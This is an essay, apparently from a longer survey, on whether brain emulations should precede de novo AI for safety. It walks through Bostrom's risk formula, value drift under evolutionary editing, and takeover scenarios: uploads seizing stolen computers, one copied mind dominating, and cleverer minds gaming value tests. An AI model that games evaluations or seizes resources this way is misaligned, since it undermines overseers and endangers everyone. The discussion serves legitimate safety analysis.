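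A little algebra shows when the reply is right. Suppose that safety research would take *S* years at today's pace, and building powerful AI would take *D* years. Uploads make safety research *s* times faster and AI development *d* times faster. Safety research finishes in time only if

*S*/*s* < *D*/*d*, which is the same as *s*/*d* > *S*/*D*.

If *S* is 50 years and *D* is 20, AI arrives 30 years too early. Speeding up both a thousandfold turns 50 years into about 18 days and 20 years into about seven days, so AI still arrives too early. To reverse the order, the speed-up factor for safety research must be more than two and a half times the factor for AI development. The order doesn't depend on the absolute speed of uploads, which is what makes the 4,000-year figure striking.

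Salamon and Shulman did have a reason to expect safety to gain more. Uploads would think faster, but the computers they used for experiments would run no faster, so those computers would seem very slow to them. At a thousand times human speed, a three-month computation would feel like 250 years. Salamon argued in the abstract that having so much thinking for each unit of computing power would favour deep theory over brute force. In the talk, she illustrated this with Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months as computers improve. The minimum would stop falling for uploads who sped up along with the computers.

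Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that half of the 20 years of AI development is spent waiting for computers, which uploads cannot speed up, while safety research is 95% thought and 5% waiting. If researchers think a thousand times faster, AI development takes just over ten years and safety research about two and a half, so safety research finishes first. But if half of the safety research is also waiting, it takes 25 years and finishes about 15 years too late.

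The key question is whether making AI safe depends mostly on thought or on experiment. In 2011 many people at the Singularity Institute expected the problem to be largely mathematical, which would suit uploads that think fast. Much safety research since then has involved experiments on large trained models, which weakens the argument for uploads first. Critics at the time also pointed out that slow computers might encourage clever programming without much understanding, and that a researcher can have a deep theory of intelligence and no interest in safety.

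Fast uploads could also supervise later AI. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would have almost 17 minutes to consider each second of an AI's activity. This would be an advantage if the AI ran at about human speed, but the upload would lose it if the AI could also run a thousand times faster on the same hardware.

The balance between *s* and *d* also depends on who gets uploaded. Safety researchers would want the extra speed because they think lives depend on their work, and AI developers would want it to keep rivals from beating them. If uploading started out expensive, the best-funded developers would probably get it first.

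Defenders of uploads answered that a single authority in control of the technology could forbid dangerous work altogether and spend billions of subjective years on safe AI if necessary. They hoped that governments would have time to set up such control, because the first uploads would need rare and costly hardware and commercial use might be years away. The lead-time argument, however, requires plentiful hardware from the start, because uploads would run slowly without it, and plentiful hardware would make uploads hard to control. For uploads to be both fast and controlled, an authority would have to own most of the world's fast computers before the first upload ran.

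### An unstable world that may be hard to bring about

Salamon and Shulman thought a world of uploads would be unstable for other reasons besides AGI research. People could try out variations on brains or education and copy whichever worked best, although Salamon warned that edited minds could quickly become inhuman. Copies of a single person might also come to dominate through hacking as well as trade. But they also considered the present unstable, and Salamon thought uploads would probably improve the odds of leaving it safely.

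She doubted, for practical reasons, that anyone could make uploads come first. Extra effort would hardly change the pace of computer hardware, and laboratories were already having some success in automating brain imaging. The most likely bottleneck was therefore computational neuroscience, which would interpret the images, and more funding might help there. She could not estimate how much the same funding would speed up brain-like AI, so she concluded only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating.

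The talk briefly raised another order of events, in which people build a limited and partly controlled AGI, use it to develop emulation, and then have the uploads design more powerful AI. Emulation would then not have to produce human-level minds before any AI project did, but people would have to trust an AI with the work before any uploads existed to help keep it safe.

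## 2010 to 2025: how uploads themselves could go wrong

Whoever holds an upload's file can edit it, so the upload may not stay about as human as the person it came from. People who hoped for uploads first were counting on uploads staying that way.

### Breeding a cleverer brain

Researchers could improve an emulated brain by trial and error without understanding how it works. In 2010 Shulman pointed out that programmers could alter an emulation to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expected most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill, but a few might be more productive than the original. In an evolutionary search, a laboratory would repeatedly make a small change to each of many copies, give them all the same hard problems and, as in Shulman's teaching experiments, start the next round with only the best performers.

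According to an argument that circulated online later in the decade, this could end badly even if everyone in the laboratory meant well. The search favours intelligence because a laboratory can measure it. Nobody knows which features of a brain carry a person's values, so nobody can program the software to leave them alone. A change that makes a copy quicker at mathematics might also make her slightly less compassionate, and she would still win her round. After enough rounds, the winner could be far more intelligent than any human and no longer want what the original person wanted, which might make her as dangerous as an unfriendly AI.

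Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. But evolutionary search produces modifications whose effects on an upload's values aren't known in advance, so even an upload with excellent values could accept one that corrupts them.

The search might not work at all. Hanson assumes that nobody can usefully rearrange a brain, and random changes to anything so intricate will mostly do harm. Some people do function well after surgeons have removed half of their brain, so brains are more robust than they seem. But surviving damage is very different from becoming smarter, and no one can test the idea until an upload exists.

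### What careful editing would need

The natural reply is that changes can be tested before they are accepted. A laboratory could alter one copy slightly, watch her for a long time, and go back to the saved original if she seemed worse. A moderately improved upload could also work out how to make the next change with less damage, or stop enhancing herself and use her intelligence to design a friendly AI. She might eventually understand her own mind well enough to improve it without further drift, and the hope is that she would reach that point before she had drifted far.

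This is sensible, but it requires a very good test of values. Suppose that each generation produces 100 cleverer copies, and that half of them have lost some of their concern for other people. The laboratory's test catches 95% of the damaged copies and never rejects a sound one, so 50 sound copies and two or three damaged ones pass. If the laboratory picks the next generation's parent at random from those that pass, it has just under a 5% chance of picking a damaged one. Over 20 generations, the chance that it never picks a damaged one is only about 38%. The real chance could well be lower, because cleverer copies would be better at guessing what the testers wanted to see.

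The laboratory must compare each copy with the original person as well as with the copy's parent. If every generation keeps 98% of its parent's concern for others, nobody is likely to notice the change from one generation to the next, but the twentieth will have only about two-thirds of the original's concern. An altered upload can't be the only judge of this, since her standards may have shifted too. An unaltered person avoids that problem but may not understand a much more intelligent mind well enough to judge it properly.

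Finally, the careful laboratory needs time. At a thousand times human speed, observing 20 generations for ten subjective years each takes a total of 73 days. A rival that observes each generation for only one subjective month finishes in under 15 hours. Shulman expected intense competition to push uploads into adopting changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. Slow, reversible editing therefore works only if one authority controls the technology or everyone who has it obeys the same rules.

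The people most willing to experiment on themselves may also be a poor choice for the job. If early scanning destroys the brain and often fails, it will attract volunteers who are comfortable with risk. People who can make and delete thousands of broken copies of themselves are hard to horrify. Neither trait suggests that they will be careful about their own values.

Value drift is an existential danger if the altered minds take control. But an upload may lose only some of her human values, so the result could also be much worse than utopia and much better than extinction. People in this debate expect such middling results less often from de novo AI. Critics answer that she might lose compassion but keep cruelty and the love of power, which could be worse than extinction. Much depends on whether editing removes one of a mind's aims altogether or only changes how heavily the mind weighs them,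 which might do limited damage.

De novo AI that rewrites itself runs the same risk. In principle, its designers could store its goals separately and check them after each change, which is impossible with a brain. But today's AI consists mostly of trained neural networks, whose goals are also hard to find. Competition would put pressure on both kinds of mind. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), presented at an Oxford seminar, applies its analysis to any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply.

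### Whom to upload first

Even an upload that nobody edits could become too powerful. One person with a million copies, all thinking a thousand times faster than everyone else, might outmanoeuvre any government, so it matters greatly who is uploaded. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compared this choice to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They thought an upload would inevitably become superintelligent. That is uncertain, but the choice would matter even if the upload only became fast and numerous.

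Feygin and colleagues proposed advertising worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. The project would turn away people with serious brain injuries, convictions for violent crime or certain psychiatric diagnoses, as well as its own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer. The researchers would then use questionnaires to find people who are happy with their lives and care about the welfare of others, but have little interest in power. The remaining candidates would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, partly so that the researchers could observe them directly. They borrowed some of this from NASA's selection and training of its first astronauts. Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate is an expert in AI who understands the dangers, and they would prefer to upload a whole team of safety researchers at once, in case one of them went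 rogue.

A selection process is better than uploading whoever can pay. But people who want power have the strongest reason to apply and to hide their motives. Screening that rejects 90% of them doesn't reduce their share of the shortlist if it also rejects 90% of everyone else. Months of shared living show how a candidate behaves among equals, but they are much weaker evidence of how she would behave if she had a million copies and no equals.

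Feygin and colleagues also assume that the volunteer survives. They want lifelong care for donors, who would have no secrets left, and support for their families, whose private lives would be exposed too. If scanning destroys the brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom mostly assumed, the project needs people who are willing to die or are already dead, and researchers can't select dead people by observing how they live together. The proposal also depends on someone enforcing the selection, and a government that wins a race to build the first upload may choose a loyal officer instead.

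Speed would also isolate the first upload from other people. At a thousand times human speed, she would wait what felt like nearly 17 hours for a friend to finish a one-minute answer. A Gizmodo article in which Sandberg discusses the ethical problems of emulation raises the question of whether an upload would have a right to run in real time so that she could take part in ordinary society. Alternatively, the same computer could run ten uploads at a hundred times human speed, so that she would have company. Either solution would give up some of the speed that made uploads attractive as safety researchers.

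Isolation mainly harms the upload, but an unstable mind with great power would endanger everyone. Permanent rule by one badly chosen person would be an existential catastrophe. AI built from scratch, or the few people who control it, could dominate in the same way. An upload at least has a life history that others can examine beforehand, but an AI need not want company or resent its absence.

### Stolen computers and sudden arrivals

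How far one upload or one group could get depends on how much computing power it can take. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risk depends closely on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, but uploads are more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

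An ordinary thief who breaks into a computer gets free computing time, but an upload can use that time to run another copy of herself, who can then break into more computers. If a thousand hostile uploads could seize enough machines to double their number every week, there would be about a billion of them after 20 weeks, and they wouldn't have paid for any hardware. A government that suspected a rival of preparing such an attack would have a strong reason to attack first.

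Whether emulation research should be open also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg thought open methods would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers that ran it, but perhaps more dangerous if insecurity was deep and unavoidable. They found some arguments for the more hopeful view and tentatively recommended open science and free software. Open software would make it harder for one person to dominate, but it would also make careful self-modification harder to ensure, because anyone with enough hardware could run a careless evolutionary search. A monopoly could prevent such searches, but only by concentrating power in the way people fear. Which policy seems safer depends on whether one is more worried about accidents or about whoever would hold the monopoly.

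Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual. Suppose running one upload costs $1 billion a year at first and the cost halves every two years, so that it takes about 40 years to fall to $1,000 a year. If a laboratory succeeds at the start of that period, society gets a few very expensive uploads and has decades to adapt, but if it succeeds at the end, almost anyone can run an upload within weeks. Feygin and colleagues wanted to move quickly for the same reason. But slow uploads would not have the extra thinking time that Salamon hoped they would spend on AI safety.

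With less confidence, Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of uploads would then be larger. Once neuroscientists filled the remaining gap in their knowledge, thousands of stored scans could be run at once, producing a varied society instead of a single upload with no rivals. Uploads would then arrive suddenly, as Hanson feared, but that may be worth accepting if the greater worry is that one person will dominate.

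Uploads could also be easy targets in a conventional war. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if uploads lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson imagines, a few big bombs could wipe them all out. It adds that fast minds might solve nuclear weapons and global warming before those threats got out of hand. Bombing the cities would threaten humanity's survival only if few biological people were left or the survivors could not manage without uploads. Theft and first strikes are more plainly existential dangers, and de novo AI shares them completely because it can run on stolen computers too.

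### What safety would do to uploads

If uploads can suffer, many of the precautions against dangerous ones could do a great deal of harm. Researchers would test uploads in staged situations, confine them, reset them and delete the ones that failed.

The harm could start long before anyone makes a faithful copy of a person. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Roughly, researchers should do to an emulated mouse only what they could justify doing to a real one. Early human emulations would be harder cases. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights but a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes. A mistake in modelling how neurons learn might leave someone confused and unable to say so. He asked when researchers should switch such a mind off, and whether they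 should store it indefinitely instead.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) gave the fullest account of what might happen next. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first she is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind works like a dreaming or psychotic person's, and she plausibly already has experiences. She needs roughly another million years of adjustment before she can think clearly.

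To make her safe, the company then lets her believe that she has escaped and offers her false opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It induces fear or stress alongside unwanted thoughts until she stops having those thoughts. It also tests whether bereavement and betrayal will turn her against people. She and her copies go through more than 10 billion subjective years of this testing and conditioning before she goes on general sale.

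Bradley and Saad use Emma as an example, not a forecast, to identify ten wrongs that safety work could easily involve: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They add that a mind so unlike ours might also suffer in ways humans cannot imagine.

The company could reply that Emma's life is good overall and that the alternative was never to create her. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company would pay for enough pleasure to make up for the harm, just as most people who buy meat don't pay extra for happy cows. They also argue that later pleasure doesn't cancel a wrong, and that making one copy happy does nothing for one the company has already deleted. If the company says a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win the race, they point out that every rival can say the same, and that the excuse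 helps create the race. The company also can't easily plead self-defence, because it chose to create Emma knowing she might be dangerous, and it destroyed many early versions that were too muddled to threaten anyone.

Giving Emma values that lead her to consent would not easily solve the problem either. The company would have to shape those values before she could agree to anything, and tests that depend on deceiving her are hard to reconcile with informed consent.

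This concern applies even if we aren't certain that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the probability that she is at 50% or more, and unreasonable, on current evidence, to put less than a 1% chance on her having interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, 10 billion subjective years of testing amount to 100 million expected years of a person's life, which is far more risk than people accept from an airline.

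This is a strong argument about Emma, but she is not quite what supporters of uploads first have in mind. She is an average of thousands of people, and the company has to give her values it can accept. A faithful copy of a kind volunteer would already have her own values, and the volunteer could agree to the testing before the scan, so much of the brainwashing would be unnecessary. Deception, confinement and deletion are harder to avoid, because Shulman's exhaustive tests include staged situations, which work poorly if the upload knows they are staged. Consent also has limits. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an upload has to honour a contract that only the original person signed, and whether anyone may switch her off if she loses interest in the work.

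These harms fall mainly on individuals, and humanity could survive them indefinitely. But if uploads make up most of the population, the harms also affect the quality of the future, since a society in which most minds live like Emma is very far from utopia. If uploads are not conscious, they cannot suffer, but a world they have taken over might contain nobody who enjoys it. Scientific American treats that possibility as a reason not to upload people at all.

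Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the near-term successors of today's language models. The case that those systems have experiences is weaker than for a copied brain, so the same treatment is less certain to hurt anyone. People may also be slower to notice any harm, because companies expect to sell such systems soon and have a reason to discount the systems' interests. Emma's makers have a similar incentive, since their business depends on Emma not appearing to suffer, whether or not she does.

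## 2014 to 2019: adding up the risk of two transitions

If uploads come first, humanity has to survive the uploads and then, most likely, de novo AI as well. Salamon and others had already said that AI would probably follow uploads, but Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, made this second danger central to the comparison. He observed that emulation looks more appealing the harder AI seems to control, and he wanted to check several things before anyone pursued emulation for that reason.

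### Three advantages, each open to doubt

The first supposed advantage of uploads is that people already know the strengths and weaknesses of human minds but have no experience of human-level AI. Bostrom found this plausible for an unmodified upload. The knowledge helps much less once someone tries to make the upload more intelligent, because people can know what a mind does now without knowing how it will respond to changes. Careful programmers might even design an AI that stays understandable as it improves. Most AI developers now train neural networks that are far from that ideal, so this possibility is a weaker objection than it was in 2014.

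Another advantage is that uploads would inherit human values, though Bostrom doubted that early copies would be faithful enough. He also shared the worry that even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly when given a chance to rule the world. He granted that an upload would be more likely than an AI to want recognisably human things, but said that whether this is reassuring depends on one's view of human nature. In a footnote he asked how much value the future would lose if it followed the desires of one random human instead of everyone's. The answer might depend heavily on whether this means the person's current desires or those they would have after long reflection. This matters more for reaching utopia than for survival, because people could survive for a very long time under one ordinary person's unexamined wishes without coming near the best future they could have had.

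The last of the three is a slower takeoff, which Bostrom saw two possible reasons to expect. Emulating a brain uses computing power less efficiently than a well-designed AI could, so there might be less of a hardware overhang (spare computing power that lets the first machine minds multiply or improve very quickly). An AI might also use all the available hardware to form one giant intellect, while uploads would surpass humanity only in speed and numbers. He wasn't convinced that either reason would hold. A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which many powers compete and none dominates. Sandberg had counted this in favour of uploads, but Bostrom thought it very doubtful that such an outcome was desirable.

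### Whether uploads would arrive more abruptly

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, thought that uploads might bring the more sudden change. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, she observed that technology nearly always improves smoothly, but emulation could be an exception because engineers would be "stealing" a finished design instead of working it out for themselves. She compared this to trying to steal nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools would give people nothing for years, until one small improvement opened the door. Similarly, a nearly complete model of a brain might be useless, while a slightly better one might be able to do a person's job.

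Someone in the same discussion replied that there is a continuum between learning a few useful principles from brains and copying them in detail, so partial knowledge could be useful along the way and progress might look smooth after all. That is a fair point, but many of the intermediate products would be neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considered especially unsafe. Emulation could also arrive gradually if computing power were the last obstacle, and Bostrom noted that this would tend to slow the takeoff.

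He did expect emulation to give more warning than AI. An unexpected idea might suddenly make AI possible, but emulation requires scanning facilities, image-processing software and detailed models of neurons, all of which take years of visible work. In 2014 he was confident that emulation was at least 15 or 20 years away. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, adds in its profile of whole brain emulation that scientists will very probably emulate simple animals such as *C. elegans* first. None of this really answers Grace, because a change can be sudden even if people have expected it for years.

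### The formula

Bostrom expected AI to follow uploads because mature AI would be the more powerful technology. Copies of an AI could pass skills directly to one another instead of explaining them in words, as uploads would have to. AI designers could also leave out parts of the brain that evolved for problems software doesn't have, and add more efficient modules. AI might also be easier to patent, and it raises fewer of the moral difficulties of using a copy of a person. Uploads would not make AI obsolete, but mature AI would leave uploads useful only for preserving particular people. Humanity may therefore face only one dangerous transition if AI comes first.

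To compare the two orders, let *a* be the risk of existential catastrophe if AI comes first. If uploads come first, let *e* be the risk from their arrival, and let *b* be the risk from the later arrival of AI, given that humanity has survived the uploads. Since a civilisation can be ruined for good only once, Bostrom gives the total risk on the uploads-first path as

*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*.

The chance of surviving both transitions is (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*), so uploads first is safer when

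(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

Bostrom didn't put numbers into this comparison. As an illustration, suppose that *a* is 40%, *e* is 10% and *b* is 25%. Humanity then has a 60% chance of surviving if AI comes first and a 67.5% chance (0.90 × 0.75) if uploads come first, a difference of 7.5 percentage points.

The break-even value of *b* is

1 − (1 − *a*)/(1 − *e*) = 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 33.3%.

Uploads must therefore lower the AI risk from 40% to below 33.3%, a cut of more than one sixth, to outweigh the 10% risk they add. If the AI risk stayed at 40%, the chance of survival would fall from 60% to 54%.

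The size of this cut depends heavily on how dangerous AI would have been without uploads. The table keeps the risk from uploads at 10% and varies the risk if AI comes first.

| Risk if AI comes first | Break-even risk from later AI | Cut that uploads must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | all of it |
| 15% | 5.6% | 63% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 40% | 33.3% | 17% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 3% |

The last column is the odds of catastrophe from uploads divided by the odds of catastrophe if AI comes first. In the 40% row, the odds are 1 to 9 for uploads and 2 to 3 for AI, so the ratio is one sixth. Someone who estimates an 80% risk if AI comes first needs uploads to help only a little, but someone who estimates 15% needs them to remove almost two thirds of the danger.

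Bostrom therefore concluded that developing uploads first should look attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about how biological humans would manage AI. He added that they should judge this by how wise and well organised people will be when AI would otherwise arrive, which may be more than they are today.

The illustration is sensitive to its inputs. If the risk from uploads is 20% instead of 10%, the chance of survival falls to exactly 60% and the advantage disappears. No one can estimate any of the three risks to within ten points, so it would be more honest to give ranges than single numbers.

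The formula also assumes that AI is certain to follow. If there were an even chance that uploads would agree never to build it, the chance of survival in the example would rise to about 79%, although a permanent ban could prevent humanity from achieving much of what it otherwise might. The formula also leaves out other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that could arise between the two transitions. Bostrom thought a successful superintelligence would remove many of these dangers, which is a reason to avoid a long gap.

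### How much uploads might lower the later risk

Bostrom gave two main reasons to expect *b* to be lower than *a*. Uploads would be fast and might far outnumber biological humans, so a new AI would have a smaller lead in ability over them and be easier for them to control. He didn't put much weight on this, because the gap could still be wide. The argument would be stronger if the uploads were copied from the most capable people or were somewhat cleverer than any biological human.

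His other reason was Salamon's lead-time argument, with a more extreme example. A cooperative, safety-minded team with a six-month lead and uploads that ran 100,000 times faster than people would have 50,000 years to work on controlling AI before it faced any competition. If the project used its lead to form a singleton, its researchers could take as long as they liked.

In a footnote he conceded that the lead might be much shorter. A singleton might also form before AI arrives even without uploads, in which case the extra time would not be a benefit of uploads.

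The uploads-first path also probably involves a tradeoff between its two risks. A large lead and very fast hardware lower *b* by giving researchers more time for safety, but they raise *e* by giving one group enormous power over everyone else. If they lowered *b* from 25% to 15% in the earlier example but raised *e* from 10% to 20%, the chance of survival would be 68%, barely above the original 67.5%. The conditions that would allow 50,000 years of safety research would also mean that a single bad choice of person to upload could be fatal.

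Another hope is that governments would learn to cooperate by going through the first transition. Bostrom described a similar argument about nanotechnology, that facing a less difficult danger first would force people to build better institutions. For uploads, the argument holds only if the first danger is mild enough to survive and there is time to learn from it before AI arrives.

Overall, he thought uploads would probably make the AI transition safer, but when he added the risk of the upload transition, he found it "very unclear" which path was better.

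### When promoting emulation would make sense

Bostrom's greatest worry about funding emulation was that the research would spill over into neuromorphic AI. Engineers usually need to understand a mind reasonably well to build one from the ground up, but they can copy a brain, or pieces of one, without that understanding. If they copy a whole brain, they also copy the person's motives. A neuromorphic AI would include copied pieces that its engineers poorly understood, and by default it would lack human motives. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom expected emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude upload.

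Funding emulation might also fail to change which technology arrives first. It could change the order only if emulation were on course to arrive slightly after AI. If emulation were far behind, the money would achieve little, except perhaps to speed up neuromorphic AI. If emulation were already ahead, the money would make it arrive sooner, which would reduce the hardware overhang but leave less time to prepare.

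Because emulation was at least 15 or 20 years away, Bostrom thought speeding it up would matter mainly if machine intelligence took a long time to arrive. Speeding up emulation might then suit someone who wants superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but is afraid to support AI directly. He considered the timing too uncertain to give this reason much weight.

According to Bostrom, promoting emulation is most attractive to people who

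- are very pessimistic about humans learning to control AI;
- are not too worried about neuromorphic AI, a multipolar outcome or the second transition;
- expect emulation and AI to arrive at nearly the same time if no one intervenes;
- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

Many people who worry about AI meet the first condition, but the third is much harder to meet, and pessimism about AI does not help someone meet it.

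Bostrom suggested that, for anyone who still wanted to promote emulation, better scanning was probably safer to fund than better models of how neurons compute. Better scanning should help AI less, and it would make a varied early population of uploads more likely, which Eckersley and Sandberg also wanted.

All of this takes what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts the interests of everyone who might ever live. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a stronger reason to hurry, because almost all of them will be dead within a century unless technology saves them. In Bostrom's example, 1% of people die each year and the intelligence explosion carries a 20% risk of extinction. For people alive today, bringing the explosion forward by a year might be worth raising that risk to 21%. He thought that faster progress towards emulation looked desirable from this perspective,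 even if it added somewhat to existential risk. But *Superintelligence 27* notes that as soon as people alive today have a reasonable chance of very long lives by some other means, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe and less reason to rush.

### Eth's answer

Eth thought Bostrom leaned towards de novo AI first, a stronger preference than the chapter states. Eth himself ranked emulation as probably the safest of the three kinds of machine mind, followed by de novo AI and then neuromorphic AI. He wanted uploads first, even though he agreed with Bostrom that a second transition would probably follow.

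Eth thought *e* in the formula was small. A brain tolerates minor damage, so small mistakes in an emulation might do little harm, whereas there is no reason to expect the same of a de novo AI. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen uploads for antisocial tendencies. Even a dangerous upload would probably not take over at once, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. People would therefore have a chance to stop it, which they might not have with a dangerous AI.

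The last of these arguments is the weakest, because none of those billions of people could copy themselves or speed up their own thinking. It holds only while hardware is too scarce for uploads to do much of either.

Eth also expected the first uploads to be more ethical than the average person. He argued that more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and that the public would probably debate the choice at length. He accepted that unethical people might pay for their own uploads, and that the argument might fail altogether in an economy like the one Hanson describes, where employers copy whoever earns the most.

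Eth thought that uploads who came from many cultures and worked together well would begin to embody coherent extrapolated volition. This is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up together for longer, where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out these wishes and act on them. A team of uploads could do some of that work by thinking faster and longer themselves. But Bostrom stresses that the proposal spreads influence over all of humanity, so that a few programmers don't have to decide everyone's future. A selected team of uploads, however diverse, would still be a few people deciding for everyone else.

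Eth thought uploads would lower *b* for several reasons. Hanson predicts that most uploads would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and Eth inferred that they would make fewer errors in aligning AI. Hanson has weaker evidence that they would also be more trustworthy, better coordinated and more concerned with preparing for disasters, which might help them stop one another from building an unsafe AI. But the world Hanson predicts is far more competitive than the present one, and a company in a tight race might skip safeguards.

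Uploads could also help more directly. One way to give an AI human values is to let it watch people and learn from their feedback, but people can give feedback only so quickly. Uploads running at a thousand times human speed could give far more. Another proposal is to connect an AI to a human nervous system so that the AI carries out the person's wishes. Engineers could connect an AI to a software brain much more easily than to a living one, and a fast upload would slow the AI down less than a living person would.

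Eth argued that if a team of highly competent uploads could not build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. This is a good reason to think *b* is lower than *a* if uploads are no more reckless than humans, but it isn't a reason to think *b* is low enough to offset *e*. Bostrom also thought that uploads would probably reduce the later risk, so most of the disagreement about which order is safer is about how dangerous the uploads themselves would be. If *e* were close to zero, any reduction in the later risk would be enough to make Eth right.

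### Why Eth singled out nanoscale neural probes

To decide which research to support, Eth listed what each of three kinds of machine mind requires. All three need computing power. De novo AI also needs AI research, neuromorphic AI needs neuroscience, and emulation needs neuroscience and, in his view, nanoscale neural probes, which are tiny devices that could record activity inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. No one had yet built probes that could do this on the scale he envisioned.

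He thought emulation needed them because much of the brain's computation seems to happen inside cells and at synapses. Besides passing electrical spikes to one another, neurons use about ten common neurotransmitters and some 200 less common chemical signals, and neighbouring nerve fibres can affect each other through their electric fields. Glial cells, which scientists long ignored, also influence signalling. Electron microscopes show the structure of dead tissue but not its activity. Magnetic resonance imaging works on living brains but is far too coarse, and electrodes that measure single cells can't follow large circuits.

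Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to get around this by combining scans of dead brains with experiments on living neurons outside the body. Eth was very doubtful, because biological systems can behave quite differently once removed from the body, and brains have repeatedly turned out more complicated than scientists expected.

A neuromorphic AI is less likely to need the probes, because its designers can fill gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms. Better probes should therefore help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. They would also help neuromorphic AI more than de novo AI, which looks like a serious objection to building them. Eth answered that emulation and neuromorphic AI have much in common and would probably arrive close together, while de novo AI could easily arrive much earlier or much later. A shift of a few years is therefore more likely to change whether emulation arrives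 before neuromorphic AI than whether neuromorphic AI arrives before de novo AI.

Some invented dates show how this works and how it could fail. Suppose that without probes neuromorphic AI would take 30 years, emulation 32 and de novo AI 50. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by four years and emulation by eight, emulation, the safest of the three, arrives in year 24, before neuromorphic AI, the most dangerous, in year 26. Now suppose instead that emulation would take 40 years and de novo AI 28, with neuromorphic AI still at 30. De novo AI would come first without probes. The same probes bring neuromorphic AI forward to year 26 and emulation only to year 32, so neuromorphic AI comes first, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

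Eth's advice therefore depends on emulation and neuromorphic AI being close together. It is also in tension with Bostrom's suggestion to fund scanning rather than models of how neurons compute, because probes that record living circuits would supply the information those models need. Eth favoured speeding up emulation only if this did not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

More generally, Eth preferred speeding up safer technologies to slowing down dangerous ones. Fewer people work on probes than on neuroscience, and fewer work on AI safety than on AI, so each additional person can make more difference. Campaigns to slow research would face opposition from powerful commercial interests and might lead researchers to dismiss every warning as alarmist. If they persuaded the most careful researchers to slow down, the less careful ones would carry on. Eth added that probes might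 also help humans think better or connect more closely with computers, which could make mistakes in AI alignment less likely whichever technology came first.

### Three views from 2019

Two years after Eth's paper, the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports emulation research, held an online workshop on many of the same questions. According to the foundation's event page, *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety* (2019), the organisers asked whether an upload could improve itself as fast as people fear an AI might, and which parts of emulation research could speed up dangerous AI. Randal Koene, the foundation's founder, interviewed Sandberg, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with existential risk. Wiley (2019), a member of the foundation's board, summarised what they said in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, which reports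 no probabilities from any of them.

Tallinn doubted that emulation would let humans keep up with AI, noting that no one could have done much to help horses compete with cars. This supports Bostrom's suspicion that the gap between uploads and AI could stay wide. It is less damaging to Eth's argument, in which uploads only have to build a safe AI, not compete with an unsafe one. Tallinn also suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of very capable uploads that are not quite human. If uploads became more capable by giving up part of their humanity, they might set off a runaway takeoff of their own before anyone built de novo AI, which would raise *e* in the formula.

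Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered AI to do much better. This is probably right as a judgement about engineering, and Eth, who wanted uploads first partly because they would be slow to improve themselves, would largely agree. At the time Goertzel was more immediately concerned about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, which he said people mostly used for selling, spying and killing. If AGI grew out of such systems, it might turn out badly because of those purposes. He wanted more democratic control of AI and more spending on areas like medicine and education. Wiley was unpersuaded about democratic control, because a majority might use AI against minorities.

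Sandberg was less worried than Bostrom about spillover. He and Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, since emulation depends more on reproducing what neurons do at a low level than on understanding the brain's algorithms. Sandberg also thought people should try to face the dangers of AI as early as possible, while the systems are still weak enough to manage. He thought the worst case would be an AI that works reasonably well until it suddenly becomes dangerous and no one can stop it.

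## 2009 to 2026: whether brain emulation research speeds up dangerous AI

Some people at the 2009 workshop who hoped for uploads still opposed pushing emulation research, because they expected it to yield neuromorphic AI first. Sandberg and Koene responded to this worry in 2019, doubting that emulation research would help AI much.

This spillover objection concerns what researchers would discover on the way to uploads, so it can hold however safe the uploads themselves would be.

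### Looking for the safe parts of the field

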